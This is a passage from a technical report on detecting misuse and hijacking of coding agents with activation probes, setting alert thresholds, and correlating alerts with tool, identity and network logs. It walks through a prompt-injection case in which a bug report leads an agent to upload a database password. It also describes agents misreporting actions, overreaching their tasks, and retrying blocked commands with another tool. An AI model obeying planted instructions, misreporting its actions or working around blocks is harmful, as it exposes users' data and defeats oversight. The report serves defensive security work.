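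Full prompts are more useful to an analyst but riskier to copy, because many people can usually search a SIEM and it may keep records for years. An earlier edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* allows software to collect prompts and responses only if the application has turned this on, for reasons that include privacy and data size. Tool calls need the same care. In the example, copying the tool result into the event would expose the database password to everyone with access to the SIEM.

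Software can keep sensitive data out of a security event by deleting known fields from the full record, as Undercurrent's redaction filters do, or by building the event from a short list of permitted fields. The second method is safer because a new field stays out until someone approves it. Neither method catches a password inside a permitted free-text field, so the event should contain as few free-text fields as possible.

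For fields that identify a person or a piece of text, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which combine the value with a secret key before hashing it. With an ordinary hash, anyone who had a staff list could hash every name and look for a match. The service account can stay in plain text, since it does not name a person and analysts need it to search other logs.

### Access, retention and privacy

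Most analysts need only the event. A smaller group of investigators can have access to the stored text and the key that links pseudonyms to names, and the store should log each use of either. Engineers who improve the monitor need scores and labelled text but seldom need to know who wrote it.

The company could keep individual scores for 30 days, session text for 90 days and events for a year. These periods are only examples, and the right ones depend on the law and on how long attacks usually go unnoticed. From the start, the deletion rules should exempt any text that an open investigation relies on. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend keeping any text that has entered an agent's long-term memory for as long as the memory exists, because an instruction planted there could affect the agent months later.

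The privacy problem remains after the text is removed. As Khatri points out, both activations and a probe's outputs derive from what the user wrote. A record that a developer's session scored 0.97 for cyber misuse is information about that developer, even if the score was a false alarm. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so nearly all the stored scores describe people who did nothing wrong.

Undercurrent's documentation discourages covert surveillance and inferring sensitive personal traits. It recommends telling users what the operator monitors and keeping the results only as long as necessary. The company should also forbid managers from using scores to judge staff. If developers were ranked by average misuse score, security testers would probably come out on top, because their legitimate work looks most like an attack.

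### Protecting the log from attackers

Attackers can write some of the text in a security log, because a file name, an error message or a quoted passage may come from an outsider's document. Human analysts can usually recognize odd text as part of the evidence, but a language model that helps with triage might follow an instruction in it. Shah and Kathrotia note that manipulated monitoring data can steer AI agents used in IT operations.

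The best protection is to include as little outside text as possible in the event. Nearly every field in the sample is a number, an identifier or a term from a fixed list. Activation monitors suit this approach because a probe outputs only a number. A second-stage reviewer reads the suspicious text, which may affect any explanation it writes. The reviewer can choose from a list of reason codes instead, with any longer explanation kept in the restricted store.

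An AI tool that reads events should treat all text in them as untrusted data. By default it should receive only the structured fields, and it should not be able to close an alert, change a threshold or restore an account on its own. Shah and Kathrotia describe a useful arrangement in which a model extracts facts from the text and a fixed rule makes the decision.

The log also needs protection from the agent. The software around the model should write each record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. That software should record the source of each tool result by matching the result to the call that requested it, and ignore any claim about the source in the text. It should keep the records in a store that the agent cannot modify.

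A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each record *r* receives a hash *h* that also depends on the previous record's hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone alters record 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone with full control of the store could recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The company can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has deleted records from the end.

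Shah and Kathrotia tested such records in 240 sessions with deliberately introduced faults. The records exposed violations that ordinary tool logs missed, and the checks that did not need a language model took only microseconds. However, the agent may still act through a channel that nobody logs, and an attacker may flood the log with events. Merging limits each session to a few events, but an attacker can open many sessions, so the SIEM should also group events by user and service account.

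## Setting thresholds and estimating the analysts' workload

The alert threshold determines how many events reach the analysts, and when harm is rare, nearly all of those events are false alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of the coding-agent company's harmless sessions, analysts would spend about 14 hours a day on alerts and find at most one harmful session. A higher threshold or a second-stage review can cut the workload to two or three hours a day, but both let some harmful sessions through. The company should decide how many hours it can spare before choosing a threshold.

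### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Suppose that a company runs *N* sessions a day and that a share *p* of them is harmful. A monitor with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* raises N × p × r real alerts and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. In the formula for precision, *N* cancels out:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

For the coding-agent company, *N* is 10,000 and *p* is 1 in 10,000. Assume a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.56%, both counted per session:

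real alerts = 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.9 a day

false alerts = 10,000 × 0.9999 × 0.0056 ≈ 56 a day

precision = 0.9 / 56.9 ≈ 1.6%

If each alert takes an analyst 15 minutes, the day's alerts take about 14 hours, which is nearly two full-time jobs.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about computer security in 2000. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

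In both examples, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than recall does. Raising the company's recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 1.6% to about 1.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would almost double precision. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alert a day.

The share of harmful sessions is the least certain number in the calculation, but it hardly affects the analysts' workload. If only one session in 100,000 were harmful, analysts would still receive 56 false alerts a day. They would see a real one every 11 days instead of almost every day, and precision would be about 0.16%.

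Low precision is harmful even when analysts have time to check every alert. Axelsson expected that frequent false alarms would lead the person on duty to ignore alarms. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half of its alarms were false. By that standard, an alert stream that is 98% false is far too unreliable. SOCs do work with streams that are mostly false, so the standard may be too strict for them, but the company should still set a minimum precision as well as a maximum number of analyst hours.

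### What the Iris probe's false-alarm rates imply

The 0.56% figure comes from Reflection's tests of the Iris Cyber Probe. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. The thresholds had been set on more difficult sessions. The probe flagged 0.56% of the SWE-chat sessions at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting.

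These rates correspond to 18 and 3 sessions. Because the lower rate is based on only three false alarms, its 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.27%, so the company might get from 3 to 27 false alerts a day.

Text classifiers did better on the same sessions. Three language models that read whole sessions flagged between 0% and 0.09% of them, depending on the model and the setting. Zero flags in 3,217 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%. The comparison is also uneven, because these classifiers used separate thresholds for whole sessions, while their published recall on agent sessions comes from scoring one chunk at a time. A company that can afford to run a language model on 200 million tokens a day should test this option on its own traffic. For most companies, the low rates are a better argument for using a text classifier as the second stage.

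SWE-chat is easy traffic for a cyber probe because most developers do nothing that resembles an attack. The rates were 5.44% and 0.98% on the harder sessions in Reflection's main test set. The next table applies both pairs of rates to 10,000 sessions a day, and every row uses recall from the main test set.

| Traffic and setting | Recall | False alerts a day | Precision | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
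| Ordinary coding, 5% setting | 94.1% | 56 | 1.7% | 14 |
| Ordinary coding, 1% setting | 80.2% | 9 | 8.2% | 2.5 |
| Harder traffic, 5% setting | 94.1% | 544 | 0.2% | 136 |
| Harder traffic, 1% setting | 80.2% | 98 | 0.8% | 25 |

The company would need 17 analysts to handle 136 hours of work a day from this one monitor. Real traffic probably lies between the two extremes. If 5% of the company's sessions came from its security testers and resembled the harder traffic, the looser setting would produce about 80 false alerts a day, a third of them from those sessions.

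The recall figures are also averages. Moving from the looser setting to the stricter one lowered recall from 92.5% to 72.7% on the deployment data in Reflection's test set, but only from 97.8% to 92.1% on synthetic attacks. A company that tests a strict threshold mainly on attacks it generated itself could therefore underestimate how much the threshold will miss.

When choosing between two settings, it helps to compare how many analyst hours it takes to find each additional harmful session. On ordinary coding traffic, the stricter setting takes about 3 analyst hours for each harmful session caught. The looser setting adds 47 alerts a day and catches one more harmful session about every seven days, so each extra catch takes about 85 hours. That might be worthwhile if the session could have exposed the production database, but not if a developer only wanted help with a forbidden port scan.

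### How second-stage review changes the workload

Suppose that a second-stage reviewer, such as a language model, reads each session the probe flags and confirms a share *k* of the real alerts and a share *w* of the false ones. Then:

overall recall = r × k

overall false-positive rate = f × w

The share *w* is easy to underestimate if it is based on the reviewer's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. The only harmless sessions the reviewer receives are those the probe has already wrongly flagged, and some of these, such as authorised penetration tests, can look like attacks to the reviewer too.

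Kramár and colleagues provide a rough guide to both numbers. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short, legitimate security prompts and 20% of longer conversations designed to resemble attacks. It missed 9% of short attacks and 14% of those spread over several turns. These were prompts rather than agent sessions, and newer models may do better, but they make *w* = 0.15 and *k* = 0.9 reasonable planning figures. With those values, the workload becomes:

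| Traffic and setting, with review | Recall | False alerts a day | Precision | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding, 5% setting | 84.7% | 8 | 9% | 2.3 |
| Ordinary coding, 1% setting | 72.2% | 1 | 35% | 0.5 |
| Harder traffic, 5% setting | 84.7% | 82 | 1% | 21 |
| Harder traffic, 1% setting | 72.2% | 15 | 5% | 4 |

On ordinary coding traffic, the looser setting with review takes about as much analyst time as the stricter setting without it, and recall is about 4.5 points higher, a modest gain for an extra component. Review helps more on the harder traffic, where it cuts the work at the stricter setting from 25 hours to 4. On ordinary traffic, review also reduces the analyst time for each additional harmful session caught by loosening the threshold, from 85 hours to about 14.

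The reviewer itself is inexpensive to run in this arrangement. At the looser setting on ordinary traffic, it reads 57 sessions a day, or about 1.1 million of the 200 million tokens.

### The two-stage systems at Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's design treats prompts that score below a lower threshold as harmless and those that score above an upper threshold as harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest, about 8% of prompts in the main configuration. Another configuration used roughly one-fiftieth of the computation of Flash alone and had a lower error, although the error bars overlap.

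To choose thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50, a missed attack at 5 and a false alarm on a legitimate security prompt at 2. The first weight is large because ordinary traffic is common. A company could choose its own weights, but hours of analysts' work are easier to agree on with the head of a SOC.

Google's upper threshold, above which a prompt skips the language model to save computing, is less suitable for alerts to analysts. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, even the highest-scoring sessions may be mostly harmless, and a second reading costs far less than 15 minutes of an analyst's time. The company should send every flagged session to the reviewer unless its own data show that the top scores are reliable.

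*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the starting version, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 read every exchange between user and model. In the two-stage version, a smaller language model read everything and escalated about 10% of traffic to a classifier roughly three times its size.

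The two-stage version used 5.4 times less computing than the starting version, partly because Anthropic had also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient. The new larger classifier alone would have cut computing by a factor of three, so the two-stage design contributed a further factor of about 1.8. Protection did not suffer noticeably. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as the two in 226,000 for the starting version.

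Neither of those versions used a probe. The smaller model had to read all traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the computation. Anthropic then replaced that model with a linear probe, which reduced computation by another factor of eight. In December 2025, Anthropic evaluated the new system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, meaning the system made decisions but did not act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

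Only about one in 110 escalated exchanges therefore ended in a flag, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. This is much better than the 85% assumed above, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic's probe had a loose threshold and probably escalated many exchanges that were easy to clear.

The final score combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the second-stage classifier's, weighted at 45%. In Anthropic's tests on recorded jailbreaks, this combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The probe's predictions also differed more from the classifier's than two classifiers' predictions differed from each other. A company that builds its own reviewer should try combining the two scores before letting the reviewer's score replace the probe's.

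Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% is per query. The same rate per session would give the coding-agent company only five alerts a day, but over a session of 20 exchanges, false alarms could add up to about 1%, as with the deception probe's per-turn rate, or about 100 alerts a day. Anthropic's weapons classifiers would also behave differently on coding work. The company therefore cannot use either laboratory's rate to plan staffing, although both systems are good design models. OpenAI's internal monitoring has a similar structure with more stages.

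### The queue these alerts would join

Even a large SOC may have little time for 57 alerts a day. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them. They investigated 37%, or about 1,600. If the seven investigated all 1,600 by hand in an eight-hour day, they would have about two minutes for each alert.

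Our company's new monitor would add only 1.3% to such a queue, but reviewing its alerts at 15 minutes each would take a quarter of the seven people's time. Two minutes would not be enough to judge an alert, because a session of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words and takes an hour to read. Even the 15-minute estimate assumes that the event identifies the right passage for the analyst to read.

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a mid-sized organisation. Spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would require nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. The paper also reports that analysts spend 80–90% of their time chasing false positives. If that is typical, a stream in which 9% of alerts are real would not seem very unusual to an analyst, but one with 1.7% probably would.

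Vendors funded both reports. Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon survey, offers an AI platform for security operations, and TandemTrace sponsored the SANS paper. The exact numbers deserve some caution, but other surveys describe the same problem. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) lists false positives as the leading operational burden, and *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that security teams spend most of their time on triage and gathering data by hand. Teams will therefore rarely have spare time to review alerts from a new monitor.

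Coding agents already take up some of the analysts' time by setting off conventional alarms. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) analysed 16.9 million alerts from organisations that use Intezer's automated triage. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI tools or agents. The monthly number of these alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026, doubling roughly every six weeks.

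Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts by what lay behind them:

| Cause | Share of AI-related alerts | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate activity | 94.1% | An installer for an AI application that sets off a ransomware rule |
| Unsafe use without an attacker | 5.8% | A coding agent running with its permission prompts switched off |
| Real attack | 0.02% | A phishing email that imitates an AI company |

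The last row amounts to about 15 alerts, and an organisation's own agent did not carry out the attack in any of them. This fits the assumption that harmful sessions are rare, but it is weak evidence for any particular rate. The alerts came from conventional detection rules, which can easily miss a hijacked agent.

The 5.8% matters when the company decides which sessions count as worth an alert. A security team would want to know if an agent dumped every password on a laptop to find one of them, even though the agent is not under attack. If the company counts such sessions, the share of sessions it wants to catch is higher, and so is the precision of a monitor that can detect them. Iris might not detect them, because it looks for cyber misuse.

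Intezer's platform closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and escalated only 5.4% to a person. Those figures don't measure how often the automatic closures were correct. Fishbein also found that a single rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict. The rule reacted to a Windows program that a coding agent was using to set up its working environment. A team with too many alerts should look for causes like this before it raises a threshold for everyone, since a higher threshold also hides real attacks.

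Some of these rules should keep firing even when harmless agents trigger them. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* describes an OpenAI Codex agent that tried to download Python from its official website. When Sophos's software blocked the first Windows tool the agent used, the agent tried variations of the command and then a second tool. Intruders often use both tools and also switch methods when blocked. The agent was harmless, but Sophos argues that such activity is risky whoever starts it. The budget for a new monitor therefore has to leave room for the alerts that agents already cause.

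### Working back from analyst hours to a threshold

The company can do the calculation in reverse, starting with the time it has. Suppose its SOC can spare three hours a day for alerts from the probe.

1. **Convert hours into alerts.** At 15 minutes each, three hours is enough for 12 alerts a day.
2. **Find the tolerable false-positive rate.** At most one alert a day will be real, which leaves room for 11 false ones. Divided by 9,999 harmless sessions, that is a rate of 0.11%.
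3. **Allow for second-stage review.** If the reviewer clears 85% of false alarms, the probe's own rate can be 0.11% / 0.15 = 0.73%.
4. **Set the threshold on live traffic.** Run the monitor silently for a week and rank the 70,000 sessions by peak score. The 84th highest score gives 12 alerts a day. With review, the probe can flag about 74 sessions a day, so the threshold is roughly the 520th highest score.
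5. **Read off the recall.** Apply the threshold to sessions known to be harmful and count how many exceed it.

Step 4 needs no labels, because almost all of the week's sessions are harmless. The company should still review the highest-scoring sessions in case one of them is a real incident. It should also check the threshold on a second week's sessions, since a threshold always fits the data used to choose it.

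In step 5, the company works out how much recall it can get within its budget. With Reflection's figures for ordinary coding, a rate of 0.11% is just above that of the 1% setting, so three hours a day allows a recall of about 80% without review. With review, the budget covers the 5% setting and recall rises to about 85%. On the harder traffic, even the 1% setting flags too many sessions, so the company would have to raise the threshold further and accept a recall below 72% with review, or below 80% without it.

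The number of known harmful sessions limits how precisely the company can measure recall. If it stages 50 attacks and the monitor catches 40, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. A test of that size is too small to detect a five-point difference in recall between two designs.

The scores must also be fine-grained enough to set a threshold precisely. The text monitors in Reflection's tests gave whole numbers from 0 to 100, so many sessions had the same score. At the 1% setting, Kimi K3 flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless validation sessions, fewer than the 38 allowed, because the next lower threshold would have flagged more than 38. Probe scores have many more possible values, and Iris flagged the full 38.

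Some monitors need more than one threshold. Alfano and colleagues found that harmless requests and harmless model output have different score distributions, so they gave each its own threshold. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged the intended share of harmless sessions. If a monitor has separate thresholds, the company should rank sessions in step 4 by how far they exceed the relevant threshold instead of by their raw peak score.

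### If the remaining recall is too low

The company can add analyst hours, improve the reviewer, or use its existing hours differently. For example, it can lower the threshold for the few service accounts that can reach the production database and raise it elsewhere to keep the total workload the same. This shifts the analysts' time to where a missed attack would do the most harm.

Security testers cause a third of the false alerts in the mixed example. Raising the threshold to the stricter setting for their sessions alone would reduce the total from about 80 false alerts a day to 58, but an attacker who took over a tester's account would also benefit from the higher threshold. It is safer to give the reviewer a list of authorised tests, with their targets and dates, so that it can clear the sessions that match.

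The company can log lower scores without sending them to an analyst, and raise an alert only if other evidence also suggests a problem.

All monitors share the same limited analysts' time. If the company adds probes for prompt injection and for deleted tests, and each has a false-positive rate of 0.11%, the three probes together could produce 33 false alerts a day. To keep the review within three hours, the company would have to limit each probe to about four alerts a day by raising its threshold, which would lower its recall. If one monitor's alerts rarely lead to anything useful, the company should give that monitor's share of the time to one whose alerts are useful more often.

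Finally, the budget has to allow for days with more alerts than average. If alerts arrived independently at an average of 10 a day, about one day in 20 would bring more than 15. Real alerts are likely to cluster more than that, because a project full of attack code can set off the monitor every time a developer works on it. Reflection's error margins for SWE-chat do not account for such links between sessions from the same project. The SOC should decide in advance what to do when there are more alerts than analysts can review. For example, they could review sessions with production access first and record which alerts nobody looked at.

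## Triaging an alert with tool-call, identity and network logs

An activation score is rarely enough to tell whether a session is harmful. An analyst also has to check records from the agent software, the identity system, the build machines and the network to see what the agent did after the flagged passage. At the rates assumed for the coding-agent company, a session with only an alert has a 1 in 63 chance of being harmful. A second sign that is 50 times as likely in harmful sessions as in harmless ones raises the chance to about 45%, if the two signs do not share a cause.

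Microsoft's security products collect many of the records an analyst needs, but their documented fields don't include an activation score. A company using these products has to join the scores to the records itself.

### From the alert to a verdict

Take the alert about the hijacked coding agent, in which the prompt-injection probe scored 0.97 while the model was reading a bug report. The analyst has about 15 minutes and works through six steps:

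1. Confirm that the monitor was healthy. The event shows that it scored every token and which version was running. If dozens of unrelated sessions crossed the threshold in the same few minutes, a faulty release is more likely than dozens of attacks.
2. Read the flagged passage in the restricted store, with the text on either side. Here the bug report tells the agent to upload a configuration file. The agent's plan repeats the instruction, which is worrying but not conclusive, because a model may also repeat an instruction in order to reject it.
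3. List the tool calls that followed, with their arguments, and compare them with the developer's task. Earlier calls cannot be a result of the planted text, although they would matter for a misuse alert.
4. Check the agent's identity and permissions: which credentials the session held, what they allowed, and whether anyone approved the sensitive calls. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording how many times an agent has used each approval. That would expose an agent that had permission for one upload and made two.
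5. Check the endpoint and network records. A tool call is only a request, so the analyst needs evidence that the command ran and that data left the machine.
6. Close the alert with a verdict.

Microsoft's (2026) playbook for investigating activity in its own AI services begins with who used the system, when, and through which service. An activation event already contains most of these details, so the analyst can read the text sooner.

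For the hijacked session, the joined records might look like this:

| Time | Source | Record | Joined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:38:50 | Identity system | The agent receives a token that can read the company's code | Credential |
| 10:42:07 | Activation monitor | The score crosses 0.90 in the bug report | Session |
| 10:42:31 | Activation monitor | The score crosses 0.90 again in the agent's plan | Session |
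| 10:42:33 | Agent software | Tool call to read the database configuration file | Session |
| 10:42:40 | Agent software | Tool call to run an upload command | Session |
| 10:42:41 | Endpoint sensor | The upload program starts under the agent's shell | Process |
| 10:42:41 | Network log | The build machine sends 2 KB to an address that no session has used before | Machine and time window |

The password was sent out 34 seconds after the first crossing, so the analyst is confirming a theft that has already happened and opens the playbook for a hijacked agent.

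Each verdict depends on a different pattern in the records:

| Verdict | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Misuse | The user asked for the harmful action, and no outside text explains it |
| Hijacking | Outside text contains an instruction, and the agent's later actions match it |
| Agent overreach | The agent exceeded its task, with no harmful request or planted instruction behind it |
| Permitted security work | The actions match an authorised test in their target, date and tester |
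| Monitor error | The passage is harmless, and nothing in the session explains the score |

An alert about an injection that the agent ignored should be classified as hijacking, with a note that the attempt failed. The probe correctly flagged the injected text, and someone still has to remove the bug report containing it before another session reads it.

An analyst needs confirmation from outside the session, such as a ticket, to close an alert as permitted work. Some attacks in Azarafrooz's cross-session benchmark end with a message telling the reviewer the earlier sessions were an authorised drill and the alert should be withdrawn. An analyst, or an AI tool that helps with triage, should give such a message no weight.

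Overreach can be hard to recognize because the agent software may drop the user's original limits when it summarises a long conversation. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If a developer wrote "do not touch production" and the summary left it out, the later model calls will look reasonable on their own. The analyst should compare the action with the full transcript as well as the last prompt.

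### Why a bare score is hard to judge

The failed-login alert shows the twelve attempts that triggered it, so an analyst can check each one. A probe computes its score from thousands of activations and gives no explanation, and a list of the activations' weights would mean nothing to the analyst.

A few additions make an alert easier to judge. The simplest is the score's rank among recent sessions. A score of 0.97 is more informative if the analyst knows that only 40 of last week's 70,000 sessions scored higher. Scores for individual tokens, displayed beside the text, show where the score began to rise. Earlier alerts on similar text, with their verdicts, help the analyst recognize a familiar false alarm, such as a test file full of attack strings.

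A company that hosts its own model can also remove the flagged passage and score the session again. If the score falls, the passage probably caused the high score. If it stays high, the analyst needs to look elsewhere for the cause. The rerun does not show whether the passage is harmful.

The alert's position is valuable because it's hard to find where a long session went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia report that, on a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Those were ordinary failures rather than attacks, and newer methods may do better.

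### How much a second sign adds

The effect of extra evidence is easiest to calculate with odds, the chance that a session is harmful divided by the chance that it is harmless. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often it occurs in harmful sessions as in harmless ones.

One harmful session in 10,000 means starting odds of 1 to 9,999. With the recall of 90% and the false-positive rate of 0.56% assumed earlier, the alert has this likelihood ratio:

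0.9 / 0.0056 ≈ 161

The odds after the alert are therefore 161 / 9,999, or about 0.016, which is a probability of 1 in 63. Suppose the analyst then finds a sensitive action, such as reading a stored password or contacting an unfamiliar address, and that this is 50 times as likely in harmful sessions:

0.016 × 50 ≈ 0.80

probability = 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) ≈ 45%

This multiplication is correct only if the two signs are independent among harmful sessions and also among harmless ones. Otherwise, the second likelihood ratio has to come from sessions that the monitor has already flagged:

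second ratio = P(action, given harmful and flagged) / P(action, given harmless and flagged)

Many false alarms come from security testers, who also read credentials and contact odd addresses, so their work causes both signs. Suppose that half of flagged harmful sessions contain a sensitive action. The gain then depends on how common such actions are among the false alarms:

| Share of false alarms with a sensitive action | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm when both signs are present |
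|---|---|---|
| 1%, the rate in all harmless sessions | 50 | 45% |
| 5% | 10 | 14% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.6%, no gain |

The last row also describes a text classifier that reads the same bug report and fires whenever the probe does. The second alert adds almost no evidence because both respond to the same passage, though together they can look like strong confirmation. A record of the agent opening a file or making a connection is usually better evidence, because it shows what the agent did rather than what it read.

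The company can measure the share in the first column with a week's silent run. At 56 false alerts a day, the run would give nearly 400, enough to distinguish 5% from 20%. If the reviewer already clears known penetration tests, the company should exclude them before measuring, because they would make the second sign look weaker than it is in the alerts that reach analysts.

The absence of a sensitive action is weaker evidence. In the first row of the table, it multiplies the odds by 0.50 / 0.99, or about one half, so the chance of harm falls from 1.6% to 0.8%. Reviewing only the alerts with a sensitive action would reduce the workload from 57 alerts a day to about one, but it would also reduce recall from 90% to 45%.

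### What Microsoft's products record about agents

Microsoft sells tools that supply some of these records. Defender is its family of threat-detection products, Sentinel is its SIEM, and Agent 365 registers and manages AI agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes how they fitted together in November 2026. Defender covered agents built with Microsoft's own tools, other agents whose developers had added the Agent 365 software kit, and some coding agents on employees' computers.

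Each managed agent has an identity in Microsoft's directory, Entra, with an owner, sign-in logs and a risk score. The company's own coding agent could join by sending its traces to Agent 365, through the kit or directly in OpenTelemetry format.

The main records for an analyst are these:

| Record | Where it is | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs, model calls and tool calls | `CloudAppEvents` table in Defender | Listing what the agent did and in what order |
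| Agent settings | `AgentsInfo` table in Defender | Checking authentication, access and available tools |
| Sign-ins and risk | Entra | Checking the agent's identity |
| Programs and connections on a device | Defender for Endpoint | Confirming that a command ran |
| Agent events in common field names | Sentinel | Searching across products |

According to Microsoft's guide to monitoring agents, an analyst can search `CloudAppEvents` by action type, such as a model call or tool use, and turn the search into a detection rule. The community query *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info*, from KQL Search, looks up an agent in `AgentsInfo` and then finds its activity in `CloudAppEvents`. It excludes agents on employees' computers.

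The largest gap for triage is in the tool calls. The June 2026 edition of Microsoft's field list for Agent 365 requires the arguments and result of every tool call, but analysts cannot yet search these or the prompts in Defender's hunting tool. An analyst could find that the agent used a file-reading tool at 10:42:33 but could not search for which file it opened. The company should therefore keep its own searchable log of tool arguments, with passwords removed.

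The agent's developer controls which inputs and outputs the traces include, so the records may be incomplete. Microsoft says Defender keeps agent session data for up to 30 days, and agent inventory and data shared with Defender XDR for up to 180 days. An analyst who investigates a bug report that sat unnoticed for six weeks may therefore find that the agent's inputs and outputs are gone.

An empty search result may also mean that the setup is incomplete. The security company LevelBlue warns that `CloudAppEvents` stays empty if the organisation has not connected Microsoft 365, and that a licence has no effect until someone assigns it. Microsoft says that since 1 July 2026 customers have needed an Agent 365 licence to search the activity of agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little code.

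On employees' computers, Defender can read a coding agent's content as it works, using hooks in Claude Code, Codex CLI and two GitHub Copilot programs. If an agent has no such hooks, Defender can inspect its network requests instead. Scalzi notes that the feature was still limited to Defender's beta channel and recommends testing it on a few devices first.

### Whether these products accept an activation alert

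According to Microsoft's overview, Defender inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses, and can block a risky action before it runs. When it detects an injection on an employee's computer, it raises a "Suspicious AI prompt injection" alert, which Microsoft's documentation shows beside the process tree. The analyst also sees the affected agent, the severity and recommended actions, according to Microsoft's setup guide.

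The Agent 365 list has no field for a score from a model's internals, though one optional field holds the agent's written reasoning. Sentinel's table of agent events, as Microsoft documented it in June 2026, has columns for the session, user, tool, model and written reasoning, but none for an activation score, a threshold or a token position. Its `AdditionalFields` column can hold any named values, so a score could fit there in principle, but no built-in rule would interpret it.

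The more practical option is for the company to put its activation events in a custom Sentinel table and join them to Microsoft's tables. The same approach works with any SIEM that allows custom data. The company would have to write the joins and severity rules itself, whereas Defender groups its own alerts into incidents automatically.

Microsoft says Defender can inspect each tool call by a Copilot Studio agent before it runs, then block it and raise an alert if it looks suspicious. Customers can use a third-party or custom-built monitor instead, according to Microsoft's announcement of the feature. Such a monitor could look up the session's latest activation score before allowing a call. A customer who cannot read the activations of the model behind the agent would have to use scores from a canary.

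If the company runs both its own probe and Defender, it should not count their prompt-injection alerts as independent evidence, because the same sentence in the bug report may have triggered both.

### Joining the records

A correlation rule needs a value that appears in both logs. Four kinds of value are available, and some match the wrong session more often than others.

The session ID is the most reliable field for joining the logs. Microsoft calls its equivalent, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, "the primary join key for a run", and a run without it does not appear in Defender's views of agent activity. The agent software should write the same value to the activation event and to every tool call. Creating a new ID for each turn would be a common mistake. The alert about the bug report and the upload would then have different IDs, and the rule would not connect them.

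Systems outside the agent software usually don't record the session ID, but they do record the credential. A shared service account makes it hard to match a log entry to one session, because if the company's 10,000 daily sessions last ten minutes each, about 70 are running under that account at any moment. Giving each session its own short-lived token solves this, because the code server can then log which token opened the file. It also lets a responder cancel one session's access without stopping the others.

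On the build machine, process IDs can link the agent's logs to the endpoint sensor's records. The agent software can log the process ID of each program it starts, and the sensor records that program's descendants. Operating systems reuse process IDs, so the rule should also match the machine and the start time. Running each session in its own container is simpler if the sensor records container names.

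Process records without an identity are easy to misread. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers, Canale and Soulis (2026) argue that every agent has a behavioural twin, the same program talking to a service unrelated to AI. A package installer, for example, keeps a connection open while it runs commands, as an agent does.

They tested this on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeating each test five times. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. The test is too small for reliable error rates, but it supports joining on identity wherever possible.

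The last resort is a time window, which matches anything that happened on the same machine soon after the alert. If a build machine makes 3,000 outside connections a day, a five-minute window contains about ten of them by chance, so a rule that accepted any connection would find a match for almost every alert. The window is useful only with another condition, such as that the connection goes to an address the agent has never contacted.

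Clocks on different machines may also disagree by a few seconds, which can make an upload seem to come before the instruction that caused it. The rule should allow for this and use the time an event happened instead of the time its log arrived.

Some network details disappear quickly. Canale and Soulis could identify the AI provider behind a connection to a shared content delivery network only while Windows kept the provider's name in its DNS cache, which was one to five minutes. An analyst who opens the alert hours later will find only an address that many unrelated services share, so the company should log DNS lookups as they happen.

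### Three correlation rules

The rules below use a list of sensitive actions that the company has to write for its own systems. For the coding agent, the list might include reading a stored credential, contacting a new outside address, changing permissions, and deleting tests or backups.

The first rule looks for an alert followed by a sensitive action:

```
for each activation event E:
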